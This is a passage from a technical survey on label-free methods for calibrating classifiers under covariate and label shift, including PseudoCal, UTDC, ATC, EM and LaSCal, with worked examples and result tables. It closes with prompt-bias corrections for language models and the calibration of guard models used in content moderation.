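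Mozafari and colleagues first tested UTS without any shift, on 12 combinations of network and image dataset. It lowered the NLL in all 12, by 7% to 95% as much as temperature scaling with labels did. On rotated, displaced and noisy versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10, UTS had better Brier scores than a temperature fitted on source data, and came close to one fitted with target labels. These alterations leave the class frequencies unchanged, so they satisfy the method's main assumption, which an influenza outbreak would violate. The study doesn't compare UTS with TransCal, which appeared a year later.

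### Mixing pairs of target inputs

A model cannot be calibrated by using its own answers in place of the missing labels. Every answer then counts as correct, so the best temperature is close to zero and the confidence close to 1. Hu, Liang and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Pseudo-Calibration* with a network that had an accuracy of 67.5% on pictures from Amazon. The ECE rose from 0.164 to 0.325, which equals the network's error rate.

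PseudoCal alters the inputs so that the adapted network gets some answers wrong. The method needs only this network and unlabeled target images, so it also works when the source data are private or lost.

1. Run the network on the target images and record its answers.
2. Pair each image with another for which the network gave a different answer.
3. Blend the two pixel by pixel, with 65% of the main image and 35% of the other.
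4. Label the blend with the network's answer for the main image.
5. Run the network on the blends and fit a temperature to these labels in the usual way.
6. Apply that temperature to the original target images.

The reasoning starts from the NLL that a developer with target labels would minimize:

average NLL = (share correct) × (average NLL of correct answers) + (share wrong) × (average NLL of wrong answers).

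The best temperature is low for correct answers and high for wrong ones. A stand-in set with the same share of wrong answers, at similar confidence, should therefore have nearly the same best temperature.

Hu and colleagues use the cluster assumption to explain why blending might produce such a set. The assumption is that classes form dense groups, with few examples near the boundaries between them. The model probably classifies an image far from a boundary correctly, and blending should not change its answer. Errors and changed answers are both more likely near a boundary.

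The assumption fails if the network confidently assigns a whole group to the wrong class. For example, the network described earlier that recognizes cows by the grass behind them would probably still classify a camel on grass as a cow after the image is blended with a little sand. PseudoCal would count that prediction as correct.

A mixing share closer to 50% produces more wrong answers and a higher temperature than one closer to 100%. Unlabeled data can't show which share reproduces the network's true error rate. Hu and colleagues used 65% in all their experiments and found that shares between 60% and 80% worked best on the networks they checked.

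The results are nevertheless strong. Hu and colleagues tested six adaptation methods on four image datasets, and three methods on a version of Office-Home in which the target lacks some of the source's classes. The table gives average ECE.

| Dataset | Uncalibrated | Temperature scaling | TransCal | PseudoCal | Oracle temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home | 0.171 | 0.095 | 0.103 | 0.052 | 0.022 |
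| Office-31 | 0.113 | 0.103 | 0.070 | 0.052 | 0.025 |
| VisDA (computer-generated → real images) | 0.162 | 0.127 | 0.072 | 0.045 | 0.011 |
| DomainNet, 126 categories | 0.126 | 0.092 | 0.177 | 0.028 | 0.013 |
| Office-Home, classes missing | 0.148 | 0.111 | 0.119 | 0.062 | 0.036 |

PseudoCal has the lowest average in every row among the methods that don't use target labels. The last row is particularly useful because missing classes violate UTS's assumption and make covariate shift doubtful. A vision transformer, a newer kind of image network than the others tested, gave a similar result on one DomainNet transfer. Its ECE was 0.115 without calibration, 0.234 with TransCal and 0.036 with PseudoCal.

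Some of PseudoCal's results are weaker than its averages suggest. With BNM, an adaptation method that encourages confident and varied predictions, PseudoCal left an ECE of 0.111 on Office-Home, compared with 0.022 for the oracle temperature. Such training may move wrongly classified images away from the class boundaries, which would explain this result, but the experiments don't test this. On sketches of 1,000 kinds of object, a network with 22% accuracy still had an ECE of 0.478 after PseudoCal, down from 0.589. PseudoCal can also make a fairly well-calibrated network worse. In one set of transfers to DSLR pictures, it raised the ECE from 0.046 to 0.066.

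PseudoCal stops working when the network has learned too little about the target. Hu and colleagues applied it at several points while training one network. PseudoCal raised the ECE from 0.077 to 0.349 when accuracy was 11%, but lowered it from 0.117 to 0.060 when accuracy was 37%. They estimated that the method needs an accuracy of about 15%. A developer without labels would need some other evidence that the network's accuracy is above that level.

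### Matching confidence to an estimated accuracy

A temperature doesn't require a label for every input if the developer has a good estimate of overall accuracy, written Â. The simplest method chooses the T for which

average confidence on the target at temperature T = Â.

As T rises from near zero, the average confidence falls steadily from 1 toward 1 divided by the number of classes, so each possible Â corresponds to exactly one temperature, which a simple search can find.

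Any error in Â becomes an error in the average confidence after matching. The ECE is never smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy, so after matching it is at least the difference between Â and the true accuracy. For example, if the earlier two-class model with a constant confidence of 0.8 has a true accuracy of 65% but the developer estimates 75%, matching gives T = 1.26 instead of the correct 2.24. The resulting confidence of 0.75 is 10 percentage points too high. An estimate 10 points too low would make the model underconfident by 10 points.

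Even a perfect Â doesn't guarantee calibration within each bin. Suppose that after matching, half the answers have a confidence of 0.9 and the other half 0.5. Average confidence and overall accuracy are both 0.7. If accuracy is 90% in the confident half and 50% in the other, the model is calibrated. But if it is 70% in both halves, the ECE is 0.2. Overall accuracy is the same in both cases, so the developer needs another assumption to tell them apart.

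#### Rescaling the source accuracy bin by bin

Penso and Goldberger's method, UTDC, takes the missing information about bins from labeled source data. It assumes that a shift reduces accuracy by the same proportion at every level of confidence.

1. Measure the network's overall accuracy on held-out source data, and estimate its accuracy on the target.
2. Sort the source examples by confidence into bins of equal size, and measure the accuracy in each.
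3. Multiply each bin's accuracy by the estimated target accuracy divided by the source accuracy.
4. Sort the target inputs by confidence into the same number of equal-sized bins.
5. Choose the temperature that minimizes the average absolute difference between these rescaled accuracies and the average confidence in the corresponding target bins.

Suppose there are two equal-sized bins, with source accuracies of 96% and 64%, so the overall accuracy is 80%. If the estimated target accuracy is 60%, the ratio is 0.75 and the rescaled accuracies are 72% and 48%. If the true accuracies on the target are 90% and 30%, the overall estimate is right, but each bin is off by 18 points.

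Penso and Goldberger compared UTDC with other methods on nine Office-Home transfers. DANN+E, like CDAN+E, gives uncertain predictions less weight. The table shows each method's average ECE and includes a version of UTDC that used the true target accuracy.

| Networks | Uncalibrated | Temperature scaling | TransCal | UTDC | UTDC, true accuracy | Oracle temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDAN+E | 0.313 | 0.168 | 0.221 | 0.080 | 0.072 | 0.054 |
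| DANN+E | 0.299 | 0.154 | 0.252 | 0.078 | 0.059 | 0.027 |
| DANN | 0.241 | 0.137 | 0.297 | 0.104 | 0.055 | 0.028 |

UTDC beats both alternatives on average for all three kinds of network. With CDAN+E, its average temperature was 2.50, much closer to the oracle's 2.86 than the source-based methods' temperatures were.

The assumption about bins can still fail badly. In the transfer from product images to real-world photographs with DANN+E, UTDC had a calibration error of 0.153, measured with equal-sized bins. Replacing the estimated accuracy with the true accuracy reduced this only to 0.146, while the oracle temperature achieved 0.012. Almost all of the error therefore came from the rescaled bins. Penso and Goldberger support the constant ratio by comparing source and target bins, but for only one transfer, from clip art to product images.

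UTDC was also run with three accuracy estimators. The default, from earlier work by Deng and Zheng, makes 50 altered copies of the source data, for example by cropping or blurring the images. It measures the network's accuracy on each copy and the copy's statistical distance from the original data, fits a straight line that predicts accuracy from distance, and uses that line to estimate accuracy at the target data's distance. Projection norm trains a new network on the original network's answers for the target inputs and predicts the error from the difference between the two networks' parameters. Average thresholded confidence (ATC) counts the target inputs for which the network's confidence is above a threshold.

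The table gives each estimator's average error in percentage points, followed by the calibration error of UTDC with that estimator, again with equal-sized bins.

| Estimator | Office-Home | VisDA | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered source copies | 3.3 → 0.087 | 5.0 → 0.078 | 3.1 → 0.072 |
| ATC | 5.1 → 0.101 | 3.5 → 0.057 | 4.3 → 0.080 |
| Projection norm | 6.3 → 0.116 | 6.3 → 0.102 | 5.9 → 0.086 |
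| True accuracy | 0 → 0.062 | 0 → 0.023 | 0 → 0.058 |

On each dataset, a more accurate estimator gave better calibration. Each point of estimation error added about 0.5 to 1.3 points of calibration error compared with using the true accuracy. Penso and Goldberger describe UTDC as tolerant of estimation errors, which is true only in the sense that all three versions still did better than the methods based on source data.

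It is unclear whether UTDC or PseudoCal is better, because neither study includes the other method. The two studies' numbers are not comparable either, because Hu and colleagues' CDAN networks had an ECE of 0.146 on Office-Home before calibration, roughly half of what other studies measured for CDAN or CDAN+E.

### How to estimate accuracy without labels

The simplest estimate of accuracy is the model's average confidence on the target. It is right only if overconfidence and underconfidence balance out, and it can't be used to fit a temperature, because average confidence already matches the estimate at T = 1. Difference of confidence (DoC) is the source accuracy minus the drop in average confidence from source to target. If the model is calibrated on the source, its accuracy there equals its average confidence, so DoC equals the average target confidence.

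#### Average thresholded confidence

ATC, which Garg and colleagues introduced, uses labeled source data to choose a threshold t such that

share of source inputs with confidence above t = source accuracy.

The estimated target accuracy is the share of target inputs with confidence above the same threshold t. If the network is right on 900 of 1,000 source examples, the developer sets t so that 900 of the 1,000 have confidence above it. If 700 of 1,000 target inputs have confidence above t, the estimate is 70%. A variant replaces confidence with negative entropy, which also takes the probabilities of the other classes into account.

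The inputs above the threshold need not be the ones that the network gets right. The estimate is exact whenever

share of inputs that are wrong and above t = share of inputs that are right and below t.

The choice of t makes this true on the source, and ATC assumes that it remains true on the target. Garg and colleagues study a simple two-class model in which one feature determines the label and another is merely correlated with it. They prove that the assumption holds if only the correlation changes, and show that ATC overestimates accuracy if the feature that determines the label covers a narrower range in the target.

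In two-class problems, temperature scaling doesn't change ATC's estimate, because it preserves the order of the confidences. ATC thus avoids the circularity of average confidence, but it can't detect errors that leave the distribution of confidence unchanged. If adversarial training matched the source and target features perfectly, the two distributions of confidence would be identical, and ATC would return the source accuracy however often the network was wrong on the target data. Penso and Goldberger's networks evidently matched the features less completely, since ATC was off by only about 5 points on Office-Home.

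Garg and colleagues compared estimators on many datasets. The table shows each estimator's average error in percentage points after temperature scaling on source data. The ATC results use its entropy version. Agreement is the share of inputs on which two separately trained networks give the same answer.

| Shift | Average confidence | DoC | Agreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, newly collected or redrawn images | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
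| ImageNet, corrupted images | 8.5 | 7.9 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted images | 11.9 | 11.1 | 6.6 | 3.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 2.3 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| 26 kinds of objects, unfamiliar subtypes | 29.9 | 29.3 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

ATC is the most accurate in all five rows, but its estimate in the last row is 18 points off, which is far too large an error for calibration. Matching confidence to that estimate leaves an ECE of at least 0.18. Shifts to unfamiliar subtypes are also among those that most need correction.

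#### Agreement between independently trained models

The agreement method trains two networks on the same data with different random choices and estimates accuracy as the share of target inputs on which they agree. It needs no source labels beyond those used in training, but it doubles the training compute. Garg and colleagues note that the estimate is reliable only if the networks are calibrated on the target, which is what the developer is trying to achieve.

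An example shows where calibration comes in. Suppose that 80% of all networks trained in this way call certain images wolves and the other 20% call them huskies. Two randomly chosen networks agree with probability

0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

If 80% of these images show wolves and the rest huskies, a randomly chosen network is right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, which is also 0.68. But if only half show wolves, its accuracy is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50, while the agreement is still 0.68, so the estimate is 18 percentage points too high. The calibration that matters here is that of the networks' votes, not any one network's confidence. Mistakes that all the networks share break this calibration, because the networks then agree on the wrong class.

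#### PAPE and other recent estimators

*Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2025) introduces Probabilistic Adaptive Performance Estimation (PAPE) for two-class models on tabular data, such as loan applications. PAPE can estimate any measure computed from the counts of true and false positives and negatives, without access to the model's internals.

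Białek and colleagues first consider the case where the model's scores are calibrated. In that case, approving an application with a score of 0.9 for "will repay" adds 0.9 expected true positives and 0.1 expected false positives. Summing these numbers over all applications gives the expected counts, which can be used to estimate accuracy, precision or recall.

However, the scores have to be calibrated on the new data. Under covariate shift, a developer can recalibrate them with weighted source data, but this already solves the temperature problem, so the accuracy estimate adds nothing. This kind of estimator is therefore more useful for monitoring a deployed model than for correcting its confidence.

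Threshold methods remain competitive in recent comparisons. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) tested estimators on cardiac images with simulated shifts. Average confidence was off by 15.1 points without calibration and 9.8 after temperature scaling. DoC was off by 14.4 points and ATC by 3.2. Adjusting each class separately reduced the error to 4.4 points for temperature scaling and 5.1 for DoC, but barely changed it for ATC (3.1).

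Other work tries to improve the score before applying a threshold. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) combines the predictions of two models, then, like ATC, counts the inputs that score above a threshold. This can help if the second model makes different mistakes. *Distance Matters for Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* instead flags inputs that are too far from the training data for the model's confidence to be trustworthy.

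Both approaches still require an assumption about the shift. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) observes that most research on these estimators makes strong assumptions about the source of the shift. In practice, the population may change while data quality deteriorates.

### A closed-form correction for graph networks

Matching average confidence to accuracy is enough to calibrate a model if the shift changes all logits in the same way. In *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?*, Abderaouf Bahi derives such a case for networks that classify the nodes of a graph. These networks average the features of a node's neighbors, so their confidence depends on the graph's homophily h, the probability that a link joins two nodes of the same class.

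Bahi's model has two equally common classes. Each node has a feature that averages +r in one class and −r in the other, with random noise of variance σ². The derivation for a node in the positive class with d neighbors has four steps.

1. A neighbor belongs to the same class with probability h. The average over the neighbors therefore has mean (2h − 1)r and variance (4h(1 − h)r² + σ²)/d.
2. The network multiplies this average by a constant a to get the logit. With many neighbors, the logit is approximately normal with some mean m and variance s². For the other class, the mean is −m.
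3. By Bayes' rule, an answer with a logit of size t is right with probability 1/(1 + exp(−κt)), where κ = 2m/s². The network's confidence is 1/(1 + exp(−t)).
4. Calibration on the source graph sets a so that κ = 1 there. Dividing the target's κ by the source's removes a and d.

With h_s and h_t as the homophily of the source and target graphs, and ρ = r²/σ² as the strength of the signal relative to the noise, the result is

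κ = [(2h_t − 1)(1 + 4h_s(1 − h_s)ρ)] / [(2h_s − 1)(1 + 4h_t(1 − h_t)ρ)].

The network is overconfident if κ is below 1 and underconfident if it is above 1. When κ is positive, the best temperature is 1/κ. For example, if homophily falls from 0.8 to 0.65 and ρ is 1, κ is 0.43. An answer with a confidence of 0.90 is right only 72% of the time, and the best temperature is 2.33. If homophily rises to 0.9 instead, κ is 1.61 and the network is underconfident. Extra noise in the features can only cause overconfidence.

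The same κ applies to every node, so one temperature corrects them all, and giving nodes different temperatures can only make the NLL worse. In this model, the temperature that matches average confidence to the true accuracy is also exactly 1/κ. The formula also limits the calibration error:

ECE ≤ ¼ × |κ − 1| × average size of the logits.

In simulations, the predicted temperatures had a correlation of 0.99 with the oracle temperatures and differed from them by 0.11 on average.

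#### From the formula to a label-free method

Bahi's method, STAC, doesn't compute κ from the formula. It estimates the target accuracy and chooses one temperature for the whole graph.

1. Estimate the accuracy with ATC, using a threshold from the source graph.
2. Run the network six to ten times with small random changes to the features and links, and measure how often the answers agree.
3. Take the lower of the two estimates.
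4. Choose the temperature at which average confidence equals that estimate.

An optional further stage gives each node its own temperature, based on signals such as how easily its answer changes. Bahi tested this stage on a simulated graph where no single temperature could suit every node, because only half of them were strongly disturbed. The stage only slightly improved the ranking of right and wrong answers, and a version without information about the graph's structure did about as well.

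With simulated noise in the features, STAC reduced the ECE from 0.203 to 0.100, compared with 0.191 for temperature scaling on source data and 0.024 for the oracle temperature. The study doesn't include TransCal. The results were much worse on five real graphs with added feature noise and homophily from 0.05 to 0.84.

| Graph | Uncalibrated | Temperature scaling | STAC | Oracle temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
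| amazon-ratings | 0.085 | 0.075 | 0.432 | 0.024 |
| roman-empire | 0.145 | 0.206 | 0.200 | 0.022 |
| tolokers | 0.132 | 0.052 | 0.168 | 0.015 |
| minesweeper | 0.123 | 0.072 | 0.128 | 0.020 |
| questions | 0.024 | 0.006 | 0.028 | 0.007 |

STAC made calibration worse than no correction on all five graphs. The oracle column shows that a single temperature would have been enough on each graph, so the accuracy estimates caused the failure. On amazon-ratings, STAC estimated an accuracy of 81%, but the true accuracy was 38%. Matching confidence to that estimate left it 43 points above the true accuracy, which accounts for nearly all of the ECE of 0.432.

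Taking the lower of two estimates helps when one of them is too high, but not when both are. Bahi suggests that estimators designed for images and text may not suit graphs, where a change in one node's features also affects its neighbors. Bahi proposes estimators that account for local homophily.

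## Correcting for changed class frequencies

Under label shift, where only the class frequencies change, a developer can estimate the new frequencies from the model's predictions on unlabeled test inputs and then use Bayes' rule to correct each predicted probability. The developer still needs labeled source data to measure how the model's predictions vary with the true class.

### Inverting the confusion matrix

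The estimator in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* uses only the model's answers, written ŷ. An answer depends only on the input. If the inputs within a class keep their distribution, the model therefore gives each answer to members of that class as often as before, so q(ŷ|y) = p(ŷ|y). Adding up over the classes gives

q(ŷ = i) = Σ_j p(ŷ = i | y = j) × q(y = j).

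The developer estimates the left side by counting the model's predictions on the test inputs, and measures p(ŷ = i | y = j) on held-out source examples. Only the new class frequencies q(y = j) are unknown, and there is one equation for each possible answer.

Suppose a classifier flags 80% of positives and 10% of negatives, and 20% of source inputs are positive. It then flags 24% of source inputs. If it flags 45% of test inputs, the new share of positives, π, has to satisfy

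0.8π + 0.1(1 − π) = 0.45,

so π = 0.5. Positives are 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 times as common as before, and negatives 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 times. With these ratios as weights w, Bayes' rule gives the corrected probability of class i:

w_i × p(i|x) / Σ_j w_j × p(j|x).

A stated probability of 0.5 becomes 1.25/(1.25 + 0.3125) = 0.8. The table shows the effect on other inputs.

| Stated probability of "positive" | Corrected probability | Answer and confidence before | Answer and confidence after |
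|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.31 | negative, 0.90 | negative, 0.69 |
| 0.3 | 0.63 | negative, 0.70 | positive, 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | tie | positive, 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | positive, 0.90 | positive, 0.97 |

No temperature could produce this correction. A temperature leaves 0.5 at 0.5, never changes an answer, and moves all confidences in the same direction.

Estimating the class frequencies doesn't require calibrated probabilities, but correcting the predictions does. The corrected value of 0.8 is right only if half the source inputs with a predicted probability of 0.5 were positive. Calibration on the source doesn't automatically carry over to the target, as the influenza example showed. In *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021), two classes were equally common in the source but split 20 to 80 in the target. Recalibrating with estimated weights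 removed almost all the calibration error caused by this shift, and using the true weights did no better.

The accuracy of the estimated weights depends on both samples. With n labeled source examples, m unlabeled test inputs and k classes, the theorem in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* limits the squared error of the weights, with high probability, to

(constant / σ²) × (‖w‖² × log n / n + k × log m / m),

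where σ is the confusion matrix's smallest singular value and ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared true weights. More unlabeled inputs shrink only the second term. For a perfect classifier, σ equals the frequency of the rarest source class, so a class that makes up 1% of the source can make the estimate unreliable even if the classifier never errs. A developer who can choose which examples to label should therefore collect equal numbers from each class.

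Sampling error can also produce impossible estimates. If the classifier in the example flagged only 5% of test inputs, the equation would give π = −0.07. The usual remedy is to set negative weights to zero. A later method, regularized learning under label shifts (RLLS), instead adds a penalty that keeps the weights from moving too far from 1 when the evidence for a shift is weak.

### Expectation maximization

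An older method, which Saerens and colleagues published in 2002, uses the model's probabilities and needs no confusion matrix. It applies a general statistical procedure called expectation maximization (EM):

1. Start with the source class frequencies as the estimate.
2. Correct the probabilities of every test input with Bayes' rule, using the current estimate.
3. Average the corrected probabilities over all test inputs, and take the result as the new estimate.
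4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

Suppose the classifier in the example is calibrated on the source and gives every flagged input the same probability. It flags 24% of source inputs, and 16% of source inputs are both flagged and positive, so this probability is 16/24 = 0.667. The other inputs get a probability of 0.053. On the test inputs, the estimated share of positives rises from 0.20 to 0.33, 0.41, 0.46 and eventually the correct 0.50.

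Now suppose the classifier is extremely overconfident, with probabilities close to 1 for flagged inputs and 0 for the rest. The average probability starts at 0.45, the share of flagged inputs, and stays there because Bayes' rule barely changes probabilities this extreme. EM doesn't correct for the classifier's mistakes because the probabilities don't reflect them.

Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, showed how much this matters. They calibrated networks on labeled source data before running EM, and found that temperature scaling was often not enough. It can leave a network's average probability for a class above or below the true frequency of that class. They therefore added a fitted constant b_k for each class:

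probability of class k = exp(z_k / T + b_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T + b_j).

The table gives the median squared error of the estimated weights after simulated label shifts. For the two CIFAR datasets, it shows results for the most extreme shift and the largest samples. The eye photographs come from a diabetes screening dataset in which the share of healthy eyes rose from 73% to 90%.

| Data | EM, uncalibrated | EM, temperature scaling | EM, with class constants | RLLS, uncalibrated | RLLS, with class constants |
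|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0080 | 0.0069 | 0.0002 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.716 | 0.305 | 0.116 | 0.288 | 0.236 |
| Eye photographs | 0.057 | 0.053 | 0.010 | 0.024 | 0.022 |

On all three datasets, uncalibrated EM did worse than uncalibrated RLLS, but EM calibrated with class constants did best. Calibration changed RLLS much less, since the confusion matrix already reflects the network's biases. However, RLLS was slightly better on CIFAR-100 when the shift was mild and the samples were large, and EM was better even without calibration when the share of healthy eyes fell to 50%.

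Alexandari and colleagues also proved that the likelihood EM maximizes is concave, so EM can't get stuck at a merely local optimum. They also proved that, when nothing has shifted, EM returns the source frequencies from step 1 only if those frequencies equal the model's average probabilities on source data. For example, the extremely overconfident classifier flags 24% of source inputs although 20% are positive, so starting EM from 20% would give a higher estimate even though nothing had changed.

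#### Estimators from 2026

*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) introduces LEIP, which estimates class frequencies by counting predicted classes instead of averaging probabilities. LEIP first counts the predictions on which the model is most confident, then works through the remaining inputs in order of decreasing confidence. For each one, it corrects the model's probabilities using the class frequencies counted so far and adds the resulting prediction to the count. Finally, it uses the full count to correct the probabilities for every input again.

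On CIFAR-10 with extreme shifts, class constants and 2,500 validation examples, LEIP had an average squared error of 0.0021, compared with 0.0032 for EM and 0.0047 for RLLS. Without calibration, RLLS had the lowest error, at 0.0053, compared with 0.0126 for LEIP and 0.0141 for EM. LEIP depends on the classifier being accurate. In the worked example, 45% of the answers would be positive even with the correct class frequencies, so counting them would underestimate the true 50%.

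Zhang and colleagues disagree with Alexandari and colleagues about how to estimate the source frequencies. They got better results for EM and LEIP by counting classes in the validation set than by averaging the model's probabilities, especially with uncalibrated networks. They also warn against judging a correction by accuracy alone. Under the most extreme shifts, correcting the probabilities raised accuracy slightly but much reduced average recall, which is the share of each class that the model recognizes, averaged across classes. The corrected model favored the common classes and missed members of the rare ones.

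Class frequencies often drift gradually, so a developer may have to estimate them repeatedly from recent inputs. A longer window of inputs makes the estimate more precise but less current. *Calibration-Aware Online Adaptation under Label Shift* (Jeong, An and colleagues, 2026) splits the error of a continually updated classifier into one part that vanishes over time as more unlabeled inputs arrive and another that more inputs don't reduce, which depends on how well the model used to estimate the frequencies is calibrated.

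### Estimating the calibration error itself

Good class frequencies also make it possible to estimate calibration error without target labels. Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues (2024), in *LaSCal*, do this separately for each class, comparing the probability that the model gives the class with how often the class occurs. Within a bin of similar probabilities, the estimated frequency of class c on the target is

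w_c × (share of source examples that are in the bin and belong to c) / (share of target inputs in the bin).

In the worked example, flagged positives make up 16% of the source, and the classifier flags 45% of the target. The estimated frequency of positives among flagged target inputs is therefore 2.5 × 0.16/0.45 = 0.889. The calibrated source classifier gives these inputs a probability of 0.667, which is 22 percentage points too low.

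LaSCal computes this gap for every class and bin, and chooses the temperature that makes the average gap smallest. A single temperature can't fully correct both the flagged inputs and the others. Confidence should rise from 0.667 to 0.889 for the flagged inputs, which takes a temperature of 0.33, and fall from 0.947 to 0.818 for the others, which takes 1.92. With the weights, the developer could correct both groups using Bayes' rule.

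Popordanoska and colleagues tested LaSCal on images, including wildlife photographs from automatic cameras (iWildCam), and on Amazon reviews with one to five stars. The table covers tests in which some classes were more common than others in the source data but all were equally common in the target data. It gives average class-wise calibration error, based on squared gaps, summed over the classes and multiplied by 100. The values cannot be compared between rows or with ECE values.

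| Data | Uncalibrated | Temperature scaling | TransCal | EM with class constants | LaSCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10.62 | 4.88 | 6.53 | 4.39 | 4.63 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.47 | 28.54 | 56.37 | 26.43 | 5.87 |
| Amazon reviews | 19.19 | 6.10 | 10.25 | 3.05 | 3.38 |
| iWildCam | 19.36 | 17.33 | 14.67 | 19.31 | 14.71 |

LaSCal did better than ordinary temperature scaling in every row. EM was slightly better on CIFAR-10 and the reviews, and much worse on iWildCam.

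LaSCal's large advantage on CIFAR-100 may come from probabilities that are too flat to be useful. With 100 equally common classes, a model that gives every class a probability of 1% on every input has a class-wise error of zero. A very high temperature produces nearly such a model, and nothing in LaSCal's objective prevents this. Popordanoska and colleagues report that the fitted temperature was considerably higher than those of related methods, and they suspect that the optimization process is the cause.

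The results for the confidence of the chosen answer are less dramatic. For one language model on the reviews, the ECE was 0.191 without calibration, 0.035 with either temperature scaling or EM, and 0.028 with LaSCal.

Popordanoska and colleagues tested the error estimate itself on a network that recognizes tumors in images of lymph nodes. The source had five negatives for every positive, and they varied the target up to four positives for every negative. The estimates stayed close to the true calibration error throughout, although they became less precise as the shift grew. With only 1,000 examples the estimates were too high, and the researchers put the number needed for an accurate estimate at about 4,000. LaSCal also did better than source temperature scaling when the target data came from new camera locations or new reviewers, where an exact label shift is unlikely.

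### Prompt corrections called "calibration"

Developers can use a language model as a classifier by describing the task in a prompt and comparing the probabilities of the possible answers, such as "positive" and "negative" for a film review. These probabilities are often biased toward one answer regardless of the review. The bias may be toward the label that occurs most often among the examples in the prompt, the label of the last example, or a label that is a common word. Researchers call methods that remove such a bias "calibration", although their goal is to improve the answers rather than to make the model's confidence accurate.

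One of these methods, contextual calibration, replaces the review with "N/A" and treats the resulting probabilities as the model's bias. It then divides the probabilities for real reviews by these bias probabilities. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) points out that "N/A" isn't always neutral. If the task is to judge whether a sentence answers a question, replacing both with "N/A" makes them match, and the model leans toward "yes".

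Batch calibration estimates the bias from unlabeled test inputs instead. For a batch of M inputs, it computes the average probability of each answer k,

average_k = (1/M) Σ_i p(k | x_i),

and picks the answer with the largest p(k|x) / average_k. With two possible answers, this amounts to calling a review positive if its probability of "positive" is above the batch average. The average can also run over all batches so far, with equal weight for each. The correction then becomes more stable, but after 99 batches a new one counts for only 1%, so it reacts slowly if the inputs change.

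Suppose a model gives four reviews probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 for "positive", and so labels them all positive. The last two are below the average of 0.75, so batch calibration changes them to "negative". This raises accuracy from 50% to 100% if those two reviews are negative, but lowers it from 100% to 50% if all four are positive. Batch calibration uses only the probabilities, so it makes the same change whether the prompt is biased or the batch is mostly positive.

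EM would use the same batch to make the opposite correction. If a model's answers lean toward "positive" more than they did on the source, EM raises the probability of "positive", on the assumption that positive reviews have become more common. Batch calibration lowers it, on the assumption that the prompt favors "positive". Which correction is right depends on whether the lean comes from the data or the prompt.

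Zhou and colleagues tested their method with PaLM 2, a Google language model, and it gave better average results on 13 classification tasks than earlier corrections. Another version adds one parameter so that developers who have a few labels can use them to adjust the correction.

#### Bias and overconfidence are different errors

Removing a bias may not reduce overconfidence. The two-class model from the previous section always has a confidence of 0.95 but is right only 80% of the time. If it gives both answers equally often, the average probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5, so batch calibration changes nothing, whereas a temperature of 2.12 would correct the confidence. But no temperature would help with the four reviews above, because all the answers would stay "positive".

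Batch calibration can make predictions worse even when the model's probabilities are exactly right. The next example has 100 messages to a chatbot, about 86% of them harmless, and a model that gives the correct probability that each one is harmless. The last two columns show the results after batch calibration, with the corrected probabilities rescaled to add up to 1.

| Messages | Probability of "harmless" | Original answer and accuracy | New answer and confidence | New accuracy |
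|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.99 | harmless, 99% | harmless, 0.94 | 99% |
| 30 | 0.85 | harmless, 85% | harmful, 0.52 | 15% |
| 10 | 0.10 | harmful, 90% | harmful, 0.98 | 90% |

The average probability of "harmless" is 0.859, so the 30 messages with a probability of 0.85 fall just below it and are now classified as "harmful". Overall accuracy drops from 94% to 73%. With each row as a bin, the ECE rises from 0 to 0.15.

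This happens because dividing by the averages pushes the answers toward equal frequencies. A developer who knows the true frequencies f_k can instead multiply each probability by f_k / average_k. In this example, the true frequencies equal the averages, so every factor is 1 and the model keeps its correct probabilities. When the f_k are all equal, the formula gives the same answers as batch calibration.

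*Unsupervised Calibration through Prior Adaptation for Text Classification using Large Language Models* (Estienne, Ferrer and colleagues, 2023) also adjusts a language model's class frequencies (its prior). The method needs only a few unlabeled queries from the task. It did better than the unadapted model with various numbers of examples in the prompt, and better than an earlier correction that used no data from the task. But a few unlabeled queries don't remove the ambiguity of the four reviews, because separating the model's bias from the true class frequencies requires outside knowledge of one or the other.

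#### Content moderation

Class frequencies are especially hard to predict in content moderation, because most messages to a chatbot may be harmless on an ordinary day, but an organized attack can fill a batch with harmful ones. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied nine guard models, language models that classify users' prompts or a chatbot's responses as safe or unsafe. Across 12 datasets, average ECE ranged from 0.144 to 0.285 on prompts and from 0.114 to 0.280 on responses. Most of the models they examined in detail gave the majority of their answers a confidence above 0.9.

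WildGuard, a guard model, was good at classifying prompts written to get around a chatbot's safeguards but was poorly calibrated on them. Its F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) was 92.8%, and its ECE was 0.349.

Liu and colleagues found that corrections for answer bias can also improve confidence estimates. Instead of batch calibration, they recommend contextual calibration for prompts, particularly when no labeled validation data are available, and temperature scaling for responses. Batch calibration can fail on one of their benchmarks, a set of harmful requests from HarmBench, which tests chatbot safeguards. In a batch made up entirely of these requests, it would label a request as safe whenever its probability of "unsafe" was below the batch's average. Contextual calibration avoids this failure because it computes its correction from a prompt without content rather than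 from the other requests in the batch.

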